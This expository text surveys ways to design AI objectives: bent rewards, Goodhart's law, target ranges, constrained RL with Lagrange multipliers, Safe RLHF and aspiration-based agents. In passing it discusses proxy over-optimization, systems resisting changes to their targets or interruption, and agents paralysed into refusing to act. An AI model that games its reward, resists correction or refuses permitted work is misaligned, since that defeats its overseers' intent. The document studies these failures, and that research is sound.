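Language-model developers can bend rewards in the same way. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on two learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They bent only the harmlessness reward. With the settings that worked best, a harmlessness score r counted as ln(1 + r) if it was above zero and as 2r if it was below.

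A larger model then compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's answers 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. If each tie counts as half a win, the harmlessness figure falls to 61%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the steeper penalty below zero. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the doubling, the model started dodging questions and became much less helpful. Removing the logarithm made little difference. Since the main comparison was with an equally weighted sum, some of the benefit may come from giving harmlessness more weight. A comparison with a plain sum that gives harmlessness double weight would help test this.

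### When is an extreme solution right?

An extreme solution is a mistake only if the designer's own values have diminishing returns. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square, with an empty square between them. One of the two earns a point per turn. The robot can't find out which, but it gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being the one.

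The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though the right square is only slightly less probable. Armstrong argues that this policy is correct if every turn is worth the same, though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure, because a robot that alternates wastes turns on the empty square. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to this policy before learning which square was more probable.

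Even slightly diminishing returns change the result. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1). This value falls very slowly, from 0.13 after a thousand turns to 0.07 after a million, but it approaches zero, while the next turn on the other square keeps its value until the robot goes back. Armstrong states that a robot that discounts future rewards should then keep returning to both squares forever, whatever probabilities above zero it gives them.

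Armstrong concludes that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their values have diminishing returns but leave this out of the formulas they write. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. He thinks designers needn't worry too much if the system averages over the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities, and the formula puts those objectives on a common scale and includes any diminishing returns. The system must also include the right objective among the possibilities and not give it a lower probability for being complicated, which Armstrong thinks is the hardest condition to meet.

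Others doubt that averaging is enough. In the discussion below *When Goodharting is optimal*, one commenter points out that the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that the candidate whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average. At 10,000 units, for example, √x is 100 and ln x is only 9.2. Armstrong suggests rescaling the candidates first, but the designer then has to choose the range over which to compare them. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* withdraws an earlier claim that averaging over possible objectives solves even the regressional variant, the mildest kind of Goodhart failure. Armstrong's robot also can't learn anything more about what its designers want, as Rohin Shah notes in a comment, and if it could ask them, it usually should.

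### Objectives that can overshoot

With diminishing returns, more is always at least slightly better. That is wrong for body temperature, water in a field or the dose of a medicine. A homeostatic objective has a target, and a simple formula for it is

−(x − target)².

If the penalty is the squared distance from a target of 100, a measure of 1,000 loses 810,000 points, whereas a natural logarithm would count the rise from 100 to 1,000 as a gain of 2.3. Squaring also favours balance between objectives, because missing one target by 10 loses 100 points, while missing two targets by 5 each loses only 50. A designer who wants a target range can measure the distance from its nearer edge.

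Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have many such targets, with diminishing returns for things like money that have no natural upper limit. A system that has reached all its targets has nothing left to gain, so it can stop. If its target is 100 paperclips, the 101st counts against it, and extra paperclips cannot make up for harm elsewhere. Pihlakas also expects such a system to resist less when people change its targets or interrupt it, because it has less at stake.

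The case is strongest when the system is close to its targets. The squared formula limits the system's gains but not its losses. Correcting one unit of error is worth 1 point when a measure is off by 1, and 199 points when it is off by 100. A system far from a target may therefore take extreme actions to return to it. Pihlakas acknowledges that someone could exploit this by deliberately pushing a measure out of range, and that a badly chosen target could make the system harm objectives whose targets are right.

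His research agenda is to train AI systems to follow both kinds of curve. This includes showing that the curves make systems safer, building benchmarks that measure how well models handle them, and changing training methods that handle them badly. The work so far has mostly produced benchmarks, including BioBlue, so there is little evidence yet that a system trained this way would be safer. Rewards with target ranges also weren't enough to teach the gridworld agents to eat and drink.

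### Missing objectives, hopeless objectives and endless checking

Changing how objectives are scored does not protect an objective that the formula leaves out, such as diversity or well-being in the recommender example. Armstrong accepts the general point in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, writing that the Goodhart problem always remains if the designers miss key variables.

The theorem about unmentioned attributes assumes that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. Target ranges can help because they break that assumption. Suppose the recommender's designers set targets of 5 each for ad revenue and engagement. Reaching them uses half the resources, and the system gains nothing by taking the rest from diversity and well-being. Targets of 7 would leave only enough for 1 point each of diversity and well-being. The designers would have to guess a moderate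 target without measuring the diversity and well-being it protects.

Taking the logarithm of a score also makes some measurement errors less dangerous. If a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, its logarithm exceeds y with probability e^(−3y), so the tail is no longer heavy. A KL penalty can then limit how much a model gains from rare, enormous errors. But the errors remain, and the logarithm magnifies errors in scores close to zero.

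Steep curves can direct all of a system's effort to an objective that it can barely improve. Suppose a system has ten units of effort and maximises −(e^−A + e^−B + e^−C). A and B start at 0 and rise by 1 for each unit of effort, while C starts at −10 and rises by only 0.01. A system maximising A + B + C would put no effort into C. This system puts all ten units into C, because the first unit adds about 220 points there and would add less than 1 if put into A. C rises to −9.9, and A and B stay at 0. That is right if C really is so urgent, but if the −10 comes from a faulty sensor or a badly chosen zero point, all ten units are wasted.

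With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them worse, and a steep penalty can make doing nothing the best option. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suggest the system ask a person for help when the curve rules out an action the plain sum would choose and no other plan is usable.

A system with curves or targets is still a maximiser. Suppose it has made 100 paperclips and there is a 1% chance that it miscounted by one. Under the squared formula, its expected loss is 0.01 points. A second, equally reliable independent count would reduce that to 0.0001, and a third to 0.000001. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the system might keep counting, or build walls around the paperclips in case someone takes one.

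Pihlakas replies that checking and wall-building should have diminishing returns too, and that a system with many objectives will eventually find a better use for its effort. This works if the formula includes the resources that checking uses up, such as electricity and floor space, because the system will then stop when the resources needed for another check outweigh its benefit. If the formula omits them, the system can go on checking.

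## Constraints as minimum levels and priorities

A designer who worries that one objective will run short can set a minimum for it. In a *constrained problem*, the system maximises one objective, or one total, while each of the others stays at or above a set level. When the system acts over many steps, researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

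maximise V0(π) subject to Vi(π) ≥ ci for every i from 1 to m

where V0 to Vm are the average rewards that policy π earns on each objective, and c1 to cm are the levels.

### A minimum for B

Suppose the designer of the ten-unit system keeps the faulty proxy, 1.1A + B, but requires B to be at least 4. The system still gains 0.1 for each unit it moves from B to A, so it moves units until B falls to 4, at (6, 4). The true utility there is about −0.02, compared with −1.0 at (10, 0).

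The direction of the error in the weight still matters, but its size no longer does, since a weight of 100 on A also gives (6, 4). A weight of 0.9 on A gives (0, 10), which satisfies the rule but leaves A with nothing. Preventing this requires a minimum for A as well.

The level matters too. These are the results with the original proxy, assuming that neither objective can go below zero:

| Minimum for B | Result (A, B) | True utility |
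|---|---|---|
| none | (10, 0) | −1.00 |
| 2 | (8, 2) | −0.14 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | −0.021 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | −0.013 |
| 6 | (4, 6) | −0.021 |
| 8 | (2, 8) | −0.14 |

A level that is one too high or too low does little damage, but a level of 8 leaves A as badly off as a level of 2 leaves B.

No fixed weight can replace the rule. Suppose the designer drops it and adds a bonus of λ for each unit of B, so that the system maximises 1.1A + (1 + λ)B. The system then puts everything into A if λ is below 0.1 and everything into B if λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every division scores 11, so (6, 4) ties with all the others.

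### How the Lagrangian method works

Most training algorithms can't handle a constraint directly, but they can maximise a sum. The *Lagrangian method* therefore uses a sum whose weights change during training. For the rule that B must be at least 4, it goes as follows:

1. Set the *multiplier* λ, the extra weight on B, to zero.
2. Train the policy for a while to maximise 1.1A + B + λ(B − 4).
3. Measure B.
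4. Change λ to λ + η(4 − B), or to zero if that would be negative. The step size η is a small positive number.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier λ rises while B is too low and falls while B is above its minimum. If λ reaches zero, only the original proxy is left. λ can reach zero too late to help, as it did for Li and colleagues' models, which had already stopped writing out solutions.

The method works well on the curved front, where A² + B² can be at most 100. With a minimum of 4 for B, the multiplier stays at zero, because the point the faulty proxy selects, about (7.4, 6.7), already meets the minimum. With a minimum of 8, the multiplier rises and, if the steps are small, settles at about 0.47. The system then maximises 1.1A + 1.47B, and the optimum is (6, 8). Lowering the minimum slightly would raise the proxy by about 0.47 per unit, which is the value of the multiplier.

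A designer who had known the number 0.47 could have used it as a fixed weight from the start. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that in any convex problem where suitable multipliers exist, the constrained optimum also maximises the weighted sum that uses those multipliers as weights. The advantage of a constraint in such problems is that the designer states the required level and the algorithm finds the weight.

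### When the multiplier keeps swinging

On the straight front there is no weight for the multiplier to settle on. The table follows it with a step size of 0.02, assuming that training reaches the optimum each time:

| Round | Multiplier | Result (A, B) | B compared with 4 | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (10, 0) | 4 too low | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | (10, 0) | 4 too low | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | (0, 10) | 6 above | 0.04 |
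| 4 | 0.04 | (10, 0) | 4 too low | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | (0, 10) | 6 above | 0 |

The sixth round is the same as the first. Over the five rounds, A averages 6 and B averages 4, as the rule requires, but every round ends at an extreme with a true utility of −1.0. A developer who stopped training at any point would get one of the two extreme policies.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same difficulty in a simple patrol task. A robot moves between a middle region and two outer ones. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much as possible in the middle, but it can't stay in the middle for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task. A weighted sum would instead give the robot 1 for each step in the middle and w for each step in an outer region. If w is above 1, the robot earns the most by staying in one outer region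 forever. If w is below 1, it earns the most by returning to the middle every other step, which leaves too little time for the outer regions. If w is 1, all schedules earn the same, whether or not they meet the requirements.

Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training. The policy takes the current multipliers as an input, so the robot heads for whichever region it has spent too little time in. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the robot's behaviour then meets every minimum in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, even if no single policy it follows along the way is close to optimal. That suits a patrol, where only the total time counts, but not the villages without storage tanks, which need water every day.

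Another solution, the *augmented Lagrangian* method, damps the swings by also subtracting a penalty based on the squared gap between B and its level. In the ten-unit example, with a penalty of half the squared gap, the first round ends at (6.1, 3.9) instead of (10, 0). Adding the gap of 0.1 to the multiplier brings it to 0.1, and the second round ends at (6, 4).

Damping also helps where the front curves inward. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on objectives A and B. A designer who maximises A and requires B to be at least 4 gets the balanced policy, which no weighted sum selects. But the plain Lagrangian method maximises a weighted sum in every round, so it finds only the other two. Ramirez and colleagues tested a smooth problem of this kind, in which every fixed weight either breaks the constraint or far exceeds the required level and does much worse on the objective.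 With enough damping, the Lagrangian method found the constrained optimum at all eight constraint levels they tried. Developers have to choose how strong the damping should be.

### Levels or penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning relies too much on fixed penalties for requirements that nobody means to trade away. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. The Lagrangian method, with the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, hit the target 15 times. It reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

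They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another of their examples, developers needed seven runs to find a weight that kept about half of a network's connections. The Lagrangian method can do this in one run, though it made each run about 2% to 5% slower in their tests.

They also argue that minimum levels make developers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated level, and lowering that level is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. If developers require a model to give no unsafe answers but train it with a fixed penalty for them, it may still give a few if that makes its other answers slightly more helpful, even though no one agreed to this tradeoff.

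The criticism applies to penalties on the whole measure, not to a fixed penalty on the *shortfall*, which Ramirez and colleagues exclude from their argument. Suppose the ten-unit system maximises 1.1A + B and loses k points for each unit by which B falls below 4. Once B is down to 4, moving another unit from B to A gains 0.1 points and loses k, so any k above 0.1 gives (6, 4). The designer only needs a large enough penalty, although a very steep one may make training harder. The formula also still produces a single number, like the bent rewards that penalised scores below zero more heavily.

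Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more natural than a constraint for a soft preference, or for a measure with no clear threshold. Brevity is probably an example, since few developers could name a length at which an answer becomes unacceptable.

### Levels for reward models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to a language model, using levels to stop it from optimizing its rewards too far. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for human judgement.

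When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell after a turning point they call a *proxy point*. Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, as measured by KL divergence, while holding both rewards at their proxy points. This method scored higher than training on a weighted sum, even though the researchers had chosen the sum's weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Treating the proxy points as minimums worked slightly less well, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. The constraints in the best method are therefore more like target ranges than minimums.

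Setting the levels 10% too low or too high gave worse results. The two proxy points also depended on each other, so levels found by varying both rewards together worked better than levels found separately. Finding the levels requires some access to the true measure, which Moskovitz and colleagues consider a weakness of every method they tried. Developers who can collect occasional human ratings could use those instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model built from a language model, and finds the proxy point by comparing that reward model with a second model that stands in for the true measure.

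### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of constraints in language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on rewards learned from human judgements. Workers compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when asked for a single overall preference instead.

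Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, in which a cost above zero means an answer is unsafe. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, they constrained the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

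Their multiplier follows a slightly different rule, in which

ln λ changes by α × λ × (average cost − limit)

after each update. The logarithm keeps λ above zero. In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04, so an average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit, would have raised λ to about 1.08.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. After three rounds, the share of its answers that workers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because from the second round the researchers also trained on newly collected prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

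A comparison with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. The lowest two and the highest three improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated Safe RLHF higher. These results don't rule out a fixed weight that works, and Dai and colleagues might have found one by trying more values. A language model samples its answers at random, so in principle the set of average scores it can achieve is convex, and some weight should make the constrained policy at least tie for the best weighted total.

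Later papers have extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also take images, with the same rule for the multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. If developers add up the scores before normalising them, GRPO can cancel a multiplier just as it cancels a fixed weight. *CAPO* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and has another language model rewrite an agent's instructions, with one multiplier for each constraint. In its experiments, methods with fixed weights or penalties failed to keep within the limits across different domains, while *CAPO* produced instructions that met them.

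### Strict priorities

Some designers want an order of priority as well as minimum levels. A system with a strict, or *lexicographic*, order compares two options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. This rules out any loss on the first objective, whatever the gain on the others. Bao and colleagues recommend constraints or orders of this kind for values that take absolute priority, though they did not test whether training with them works.

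Ranking the four versions of the assistant by safety first, then correctness, then brevity puts Thorough on top. It ties with Concise on safety, at 8 points each, and beats it on correctness by 9 to 7. But if a small revision raised Concise's safety score to 8.01, Concise would win, although it is correct much less often. If scores can take any value, exact ties hardly ever happen, so the objectives after the first almost never affect the choice. The winner may then depend only on measurement error.

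If safety has strict priority, a version that refuses every question would beat all four. It never gives dangerous advice, so it might score 10 for safety and 0 for correctness. Strict priority leads to this result whenever each answer carries some small risk.

A *thresholded* lexicographic order avoids this by ignoring any amount above a set level. Suppose the developers set a threshold of 7 for safety. Thorough, Concise, Vague and the version that refuses everything then all count as 7, and Blunt drops out because it scores only 2. If correctness also has a threshold of 7, only Thorough and Concise are left, and Concise wins on brevity by 7 to 3.

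When the thresholds can all be met, the thresholded order gives the same result as maximising brevity with minimums for the other two objectives. The methods differ when a threshold can't be met. If safety had to be at least 9 and only the original four versions were available, the constrained problem would have no solution, while the thresholded order would still pick one of the two safest. Below the safety threshold, the order is strict again, so a gain of 0.01 in safety would outweigh any amount of correctness. Smith and colleagues' minimum-first agent, which sometimes refused to move, followed a rule of this type.

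Any threshold also makes small differences around it decisive. If the minimum safety score is 7, a version that scores 6.99 loses to one that scores 7.00, however much better its answers are, while scores of 7 and 10 count the same. That may be reasonable for a legal limit, but it is hard to defend for a score that is uncertain by half a point. Zhou and colleagues add that whether an objective is a constraint can depend on the context, so a system has to work out which rules apply before it can follow them.

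### Scores at the limit

A constraint applies to a measured score, and that score can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' final cost model matched human safety labels about 86% of the time. Training that raises helpfulness while requiring this model to classify answers as safe will favour any helpful but harmful answers that it misclassifies.

Such errors matter more because systems tend to settle exactly at the limit. In the ten-unit example, the system can exchange any B above 4 for A, which leaves no safety margin. *CAPO* describes the general rule that, in theory, a constraint with a positive multiplier is at its limit. If the gauge for B reads one unit too high, the system stops at (7, 3), where the true utility is more than twice as bad as at (6, 4). A designer can set the minimum level higher to allow for this, but has to know roughly how large the error is.

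Meeting a limit during training also doesn't ensure the system will meet it in use. Ramirez and colleagues concede this but argue that penalties have the same problem.

### Rare breaches

Most of these methods limit an average, which can meet the limit even when some answers are very harmful. If nine answers each have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets Safe RLHF's stricter limit even though one answer in ten is unsafe. Limiting the average brings back the unbounded tradeoff between answers, because enough harmless answers can make up for any harmful one.

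Several later methods replace the average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), two successors to Safe RLHF are HC-RLHF, which requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each answer separately and counts it as safe only if its cost is zero or less.

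A constraint can also limit the average of the worst cases. If the worst tenth of answers must have an average cost of at most zero, the ten answers above fail, because their worst tenth is the answer with a cost of 15. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles limits of this kind for agents that act over many steps. The agent tracks its accumulated cost, and every run that exceeds the limit receives a penalty. With an infinite penalty, the agent has to avoid any chance of exceeding the limit, which may leave it with no acceptable policy in an unpredictable environment.

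### Levels that no policy can meet

Designers may set levels that are impossible to meet together. If A must be at least 6 and B at least 5, ten units are not enough. The multipliers in the Lagrangian method then keep growing without an error message, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating this growth as a warning sign. As the multipliers grow, the objective the system was supposed to maximise counts for less and less. Safe RLHF divides its total by 1 + λ, so once the multiplier λ reaches 99, helpfulness has 1% of the weight.

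*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit for each training example. This makes conflicts between limits more likely, so the paper allows each limit some slack and penalises the square of that slack. With the same kind of penalty, the ten-unit system would miss both levels by half a unit and end at (5.5, 4.5). This is a sensible compromise, but it lets the system miss a level in exchange for gains elsewhere.

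### Objectives without a level

Minimums protect only the objectives that have them. If the recommender's designers require diversity to be at least 3, diversity ends at 3 and ad revenue and engagement at about 6.7 each, but well-being still falls to zero. Utility is 16.5, up from 14.1 without the minimum.

Requiring at least 3 for well-being too would raise utility to 18.8, which is only as good as the original feed. The designers would have to set both minimums at 5 to reach the maximum utility of 20. They would also need a way to measure well-being, which they lacked.

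## Aspirations, or asking for enough

A system that meets every minimum goes on maximising whatever is left. With a minimum of 4 for B, the ten-unit system stopped exactly at the limit, at (6, 4). The designer could instead specify a range of acceptable results, called an *aspiration set*, and ask for nothing more. If the set contains every division from (4, 6) to (6, 4), the system may choose any of them, and the true utility is never worse than −0.021. Since nothing is left to maximise, the system can choose cautiously within the set, for example by staying away from its edges.

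### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in the 1950s. He argued that people usually search only until they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above a certain price.

A satisficer in this sense still has a score for which higher is better, so a minimum score does not rule out extreme choices. If the ten-unit system, whose proxy is 1.1A + B, needs at least 10.5 points, it may choose (5, 5) or (20, −10), which scores 12. If it has to score between 10.4 and 10.6 and use all ten units, only the divisions from (4, 6) to (6, 4) qualify. But the designer has to know where to set this range. If the weight on A were 1.001, the scores of those same divisions would span only 0.002 points, so separate ranges for A and B are easier to set.

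SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, rejects satisficing for this reason. Its roughly 15 part-time volunteers design agents whose goals are ranges rather than scores to maximise. For example, they would ask an AI that manages the climate to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of asking it to maximise some formula of temperature and GDP. A goal set as a range is usually easier to meet than a maximum, so the agent can choose a safer way of meeting it.

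SatisfIA also says aspirations protect against Goodhart's law. This is plausible when the danger comes from extreme scores. In the earlier example with power-law errors, options that scored above 100 had an average true value of only 0.03. Options that score close to 3 have an average true value of about 1.2, so an agent that aims for 3 does far better than one that aims as high as it can. In the climate example, though, a target temperature range can't correct a faulty thermometer or account for crops and oceans, which the goal leaves out.

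### Passing on an aspiration

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) starts with a single *metric*, a quantity that the agent tracks but need not increase. Its example is a household robot that buys apples. The household eats about 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so if it has 3 left, the robot should buy 23. The robot only has to get this number right on average, since surpluses and shortages roughly cancel out over many weeks.

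A smaller version shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time two days out of three, or stay home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The robot first works out the range of averages each action allows, which is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus and 0 for staying home.

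The range for the bus contains 2.5, so the robot can take the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, if the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the market has closed, its aspiration is 0. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

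The robot could also combine two actions whose ranges do not contain 2.5. For example, it could walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. In general, it needs one action that can get it to or above the aspiration and one that can get it to or below it. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the method gives the right average whenever the first aspiration is achievable and the robot's model of the world is correct. At each step, the new aspirations average out to the old one.

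### Several metrics at once

Most tasks involve more than one metric. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to any number of them. One of their examples is an agent that should buy ten oranges or apples in total and spend at most one euro per item. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the cost in euros, the aspiration set consists of all triples (o, a, c) in which

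o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10.

Four oranges and six apples for 9 euros would be acceptable, and so would ten oranges for 10 euros. The agent never combines the metrics into a total, because the designer has already put any acceptable tradeoffs into the set. The conditions apply to averages, though, so buying twenty oranges on half of the trips and nothing on the others also qualifies if the average price is acceptable.

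Each situation now has a *feasibility set* instead of a range. This is the set of all average totals that the agent can still reach. It is convex, but it can have many corners, which makes it slow to work with, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a smaller shape inside it. With d metrics, they choose d + 1 *reference policies* and use their average totals as corners. The result is a simplex, which is a line segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each available action also has its own simplex, whose corners are the average totals that the agent would get by taking that action first and then following each reference policy.

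At each step, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick one action freely from all those available. Also pick one action for each reference policy, from those that lead in the direction of that policy's corner.
2. For each of these actions, move the current aspiration set until it fits inside the action's simplex, and shrink it if necessary.
3. Find probabilities for the actions that keep the average inside the current aspiration set, and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
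4. Choose an action at random with these probabilities, carry it out and observe the new situation.
5. Move the action's aspiration set into the simplex for the new situation, again shrinking it if necessary, and return to step 1.

Large aspiration sets keep more options open for later, while small ones give the agent more freedom now because small sets are easier to average out. The designer can control how fast the sets shrink, and the method still works if they shrink to single points.

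Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average total lies in the original aspiration set if the world model is correct and the set overlaps the first simplex. They also prove that suitable reference policies exist for every achievable aspiration.

### Two visits to a fruit stall

Suppose an agent visits a fruit stall twice and should bring home four apples and four pears on average. On each visit it can buy six apples, six pears, two of each or nothing. The reference policies are buying six apples both times, six pears both times and nothing both times. Their totals of apples and pears are (12, 0), (0, 12) and (0, 0), and the aspiration (4, 4) lies inside the triangle with these corners.

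If the agent buys two of each on the first visit, the reference policies lead to (8, 2), (2, 8) and (2, 2). The triangle with these corners also contains (4, 4), so the agent can take this action with certainty. It then needs two more of each, and if it chooses the same action again, it always comes home with four apples and four pears.

Suppose the freely chosen first action is to buy nothing. The second visit can add at most six pieces of fruit, so (4, 4) is out of reach. The algorithm moves the aspiration towards the middle of this action's triangle and stops at the first reachable point, (3, 3). To make up for the shortfall, the agent sometimes has to buy more on the first visit. The same procedure gives an aspiration of (6, 3) if the agent starts with six apples, and (3, 6) if it starts with six pears. Taking each of the three actions a third of the time brings the average back to (4,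 4).

| First visit | Average still needed | Second visit, by coin toss | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 3) | Six apples or six pears | (6, 0) or (0, 6) |
| Six apples | (0, 3) | Six pears or nothing | (6, 6) or (6, 0) |
| Six pears | (3, 0) | Six apples or nothing | (6, 6) or (0, 6) |

The agent ends up with (6, 0), (0, 6) and (6, 6) equally often. These outcomes average to four of each, as required, but the agent never gets four of each in a single run. The proof holds for both this behaviour and the sensible plan, so the results depend heavily on how the agent picks its free action.

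### The cost of computation

Before it starts, the agent has to find its reference policies and work out where each one leads from every situation. Dima and colleagues search for these policies by repeatedly computing one that moves the average total as far as possible in a chosen direction. They couldn't prove how many attempts this takes, so they measured it in random environments with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results of each action. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, or fewer than 17 for eight metrics.

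Each attempt takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, which are combinations of a situation, an action and its result. Even these small environments have about 1.4 million transitions, and with twenty steps they would have over a trillion possible end points. Once the preparation is complete, each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of situations. With simplex-shaped aspiration sets, the bound on this time also grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics, so doubling the metrics multiplies the bound by 16.

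In larger environments, an agent could learn the reference policies by reinforcement learning. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric were promising. With one metric, the reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise it. Aspirations are meant to keep the agent from running these policies in the real world, so it would have to learn them in a simulation.

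### Choosing among acceptable actions

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking the free action:

- *Low variance* favours actions that keep the total close to its average, which would lead the fruit buyer to take two of each.
- *Information gain* favours actions that improve the agent's model of the world.
- *Closeness to a default policy* favours behaviour like that of people who have done similar tasks, measured by KL divergence.
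- *Disordering potential* is a measure of how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or deliberately caused disorder, and the agent should keep it low.

The last and most unusual one is disordering potential. In a predictable environment, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could still bring about. An agent with two choices at each of three steps, all leading to different places, has eight possible futures and a disordering potential of 3 bits. Keeping this number low discourages the agent from acquiring power it could misuse. It might also reward the agent for simplifying the world in harmful ways, such as paving over a garden, because a paved garden has fewer possible futures than a living one.

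They advise against choosing the action that scores best on such criteria, since that would be maximising again. They suggest making actions with a worse score less likely, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−β(α1g1 + α2g2 + ...))

where g1, g2 and so on are the penalties from the separate criteria, α1 and α2 are their weights, and β sets how strongly the penalties count. The expression in the inner brackets is a weighted sum. The aspiration limits the damage to the metrics it includes, but the fixed exchange rate returns for everything else. SatisfIA's members have also considered using the worst of the penalties, or applying the criteria one after another as filters.

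Simple criteria can easily go wrong, as one of the project's examples shows. An agent has seven days to collect 14 apples, and each day it can pick or eat up to six. The moderate plan is to pick two a day. A rule that keeps the aspiration near the middle of what is still possible makes the agent pick six, six and two apples on the first three days and then rest. A rule that keeps each day's change small makes it wait four days and then pick two, six and six. Both rules lead to extreme actions because they take only the next step into account. Criteria that cover more future steps, such as disordering potential, may do better but take more computation.

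The published tests do not show whether the criteria make an agent safer. Dima and colleagues' simulations measured only the search for reference policies, apart from one recorded run on a five-by-five grid with two metrics. In that run, the aspiration set shrank smoothly and the final result was inside the original set.

### Acceptable averages, disastrous results

In the ten-unit example, suppose the system tosses a coin and chooses (15, −5) on heads and (−5, 15) on tails. The average is (5, 5), the best division available, so the policy satisfies an aspiration on averages. But the true utility is −148 whichever way the coin lands.

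Heitzig, Dima and Fischer make the same point about the climate. An agent that has to restore the pre-industrial temperature on average might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to avoid this by using intermediate actions, but their proof covers only the average. They suggest that a more demanding goal could also limit the spread of the results. For the apple buyer, the goal might be an average stock of 26 apples, with a standard deviation of at most 3 and at least 10 apples in all but the worst 5% of cases.

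In the ten-unit example, limiting the standard deviation to 3 would rule out the coin toss above. The worst coin toss still allowed would be between (8, 2) and (2, 8), with a true utility of −0.14. But the limit would not rule out rare disasters. The system could choose (5, 5) almost always, (95, −85) once in 2,000 runs and (−85, 95) just as rarely. The average would still be (5, 5) and the standard deviation only 2.8. A rule about the worst 5% of cases would not prevent this either, because the disasters make up only 0.1%.

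Dima and colleagues' method can limit the probability of a disaster directly. The designer adds a metric that is 1 if a run ends badly, for instance with A or B below 2, and 0 otherwise. The average of this metric is the probability of a bad ending, so the aspiration set can cap that probability. The agent must then track how much A and B it has, which increases the number of situations it has to plan for.

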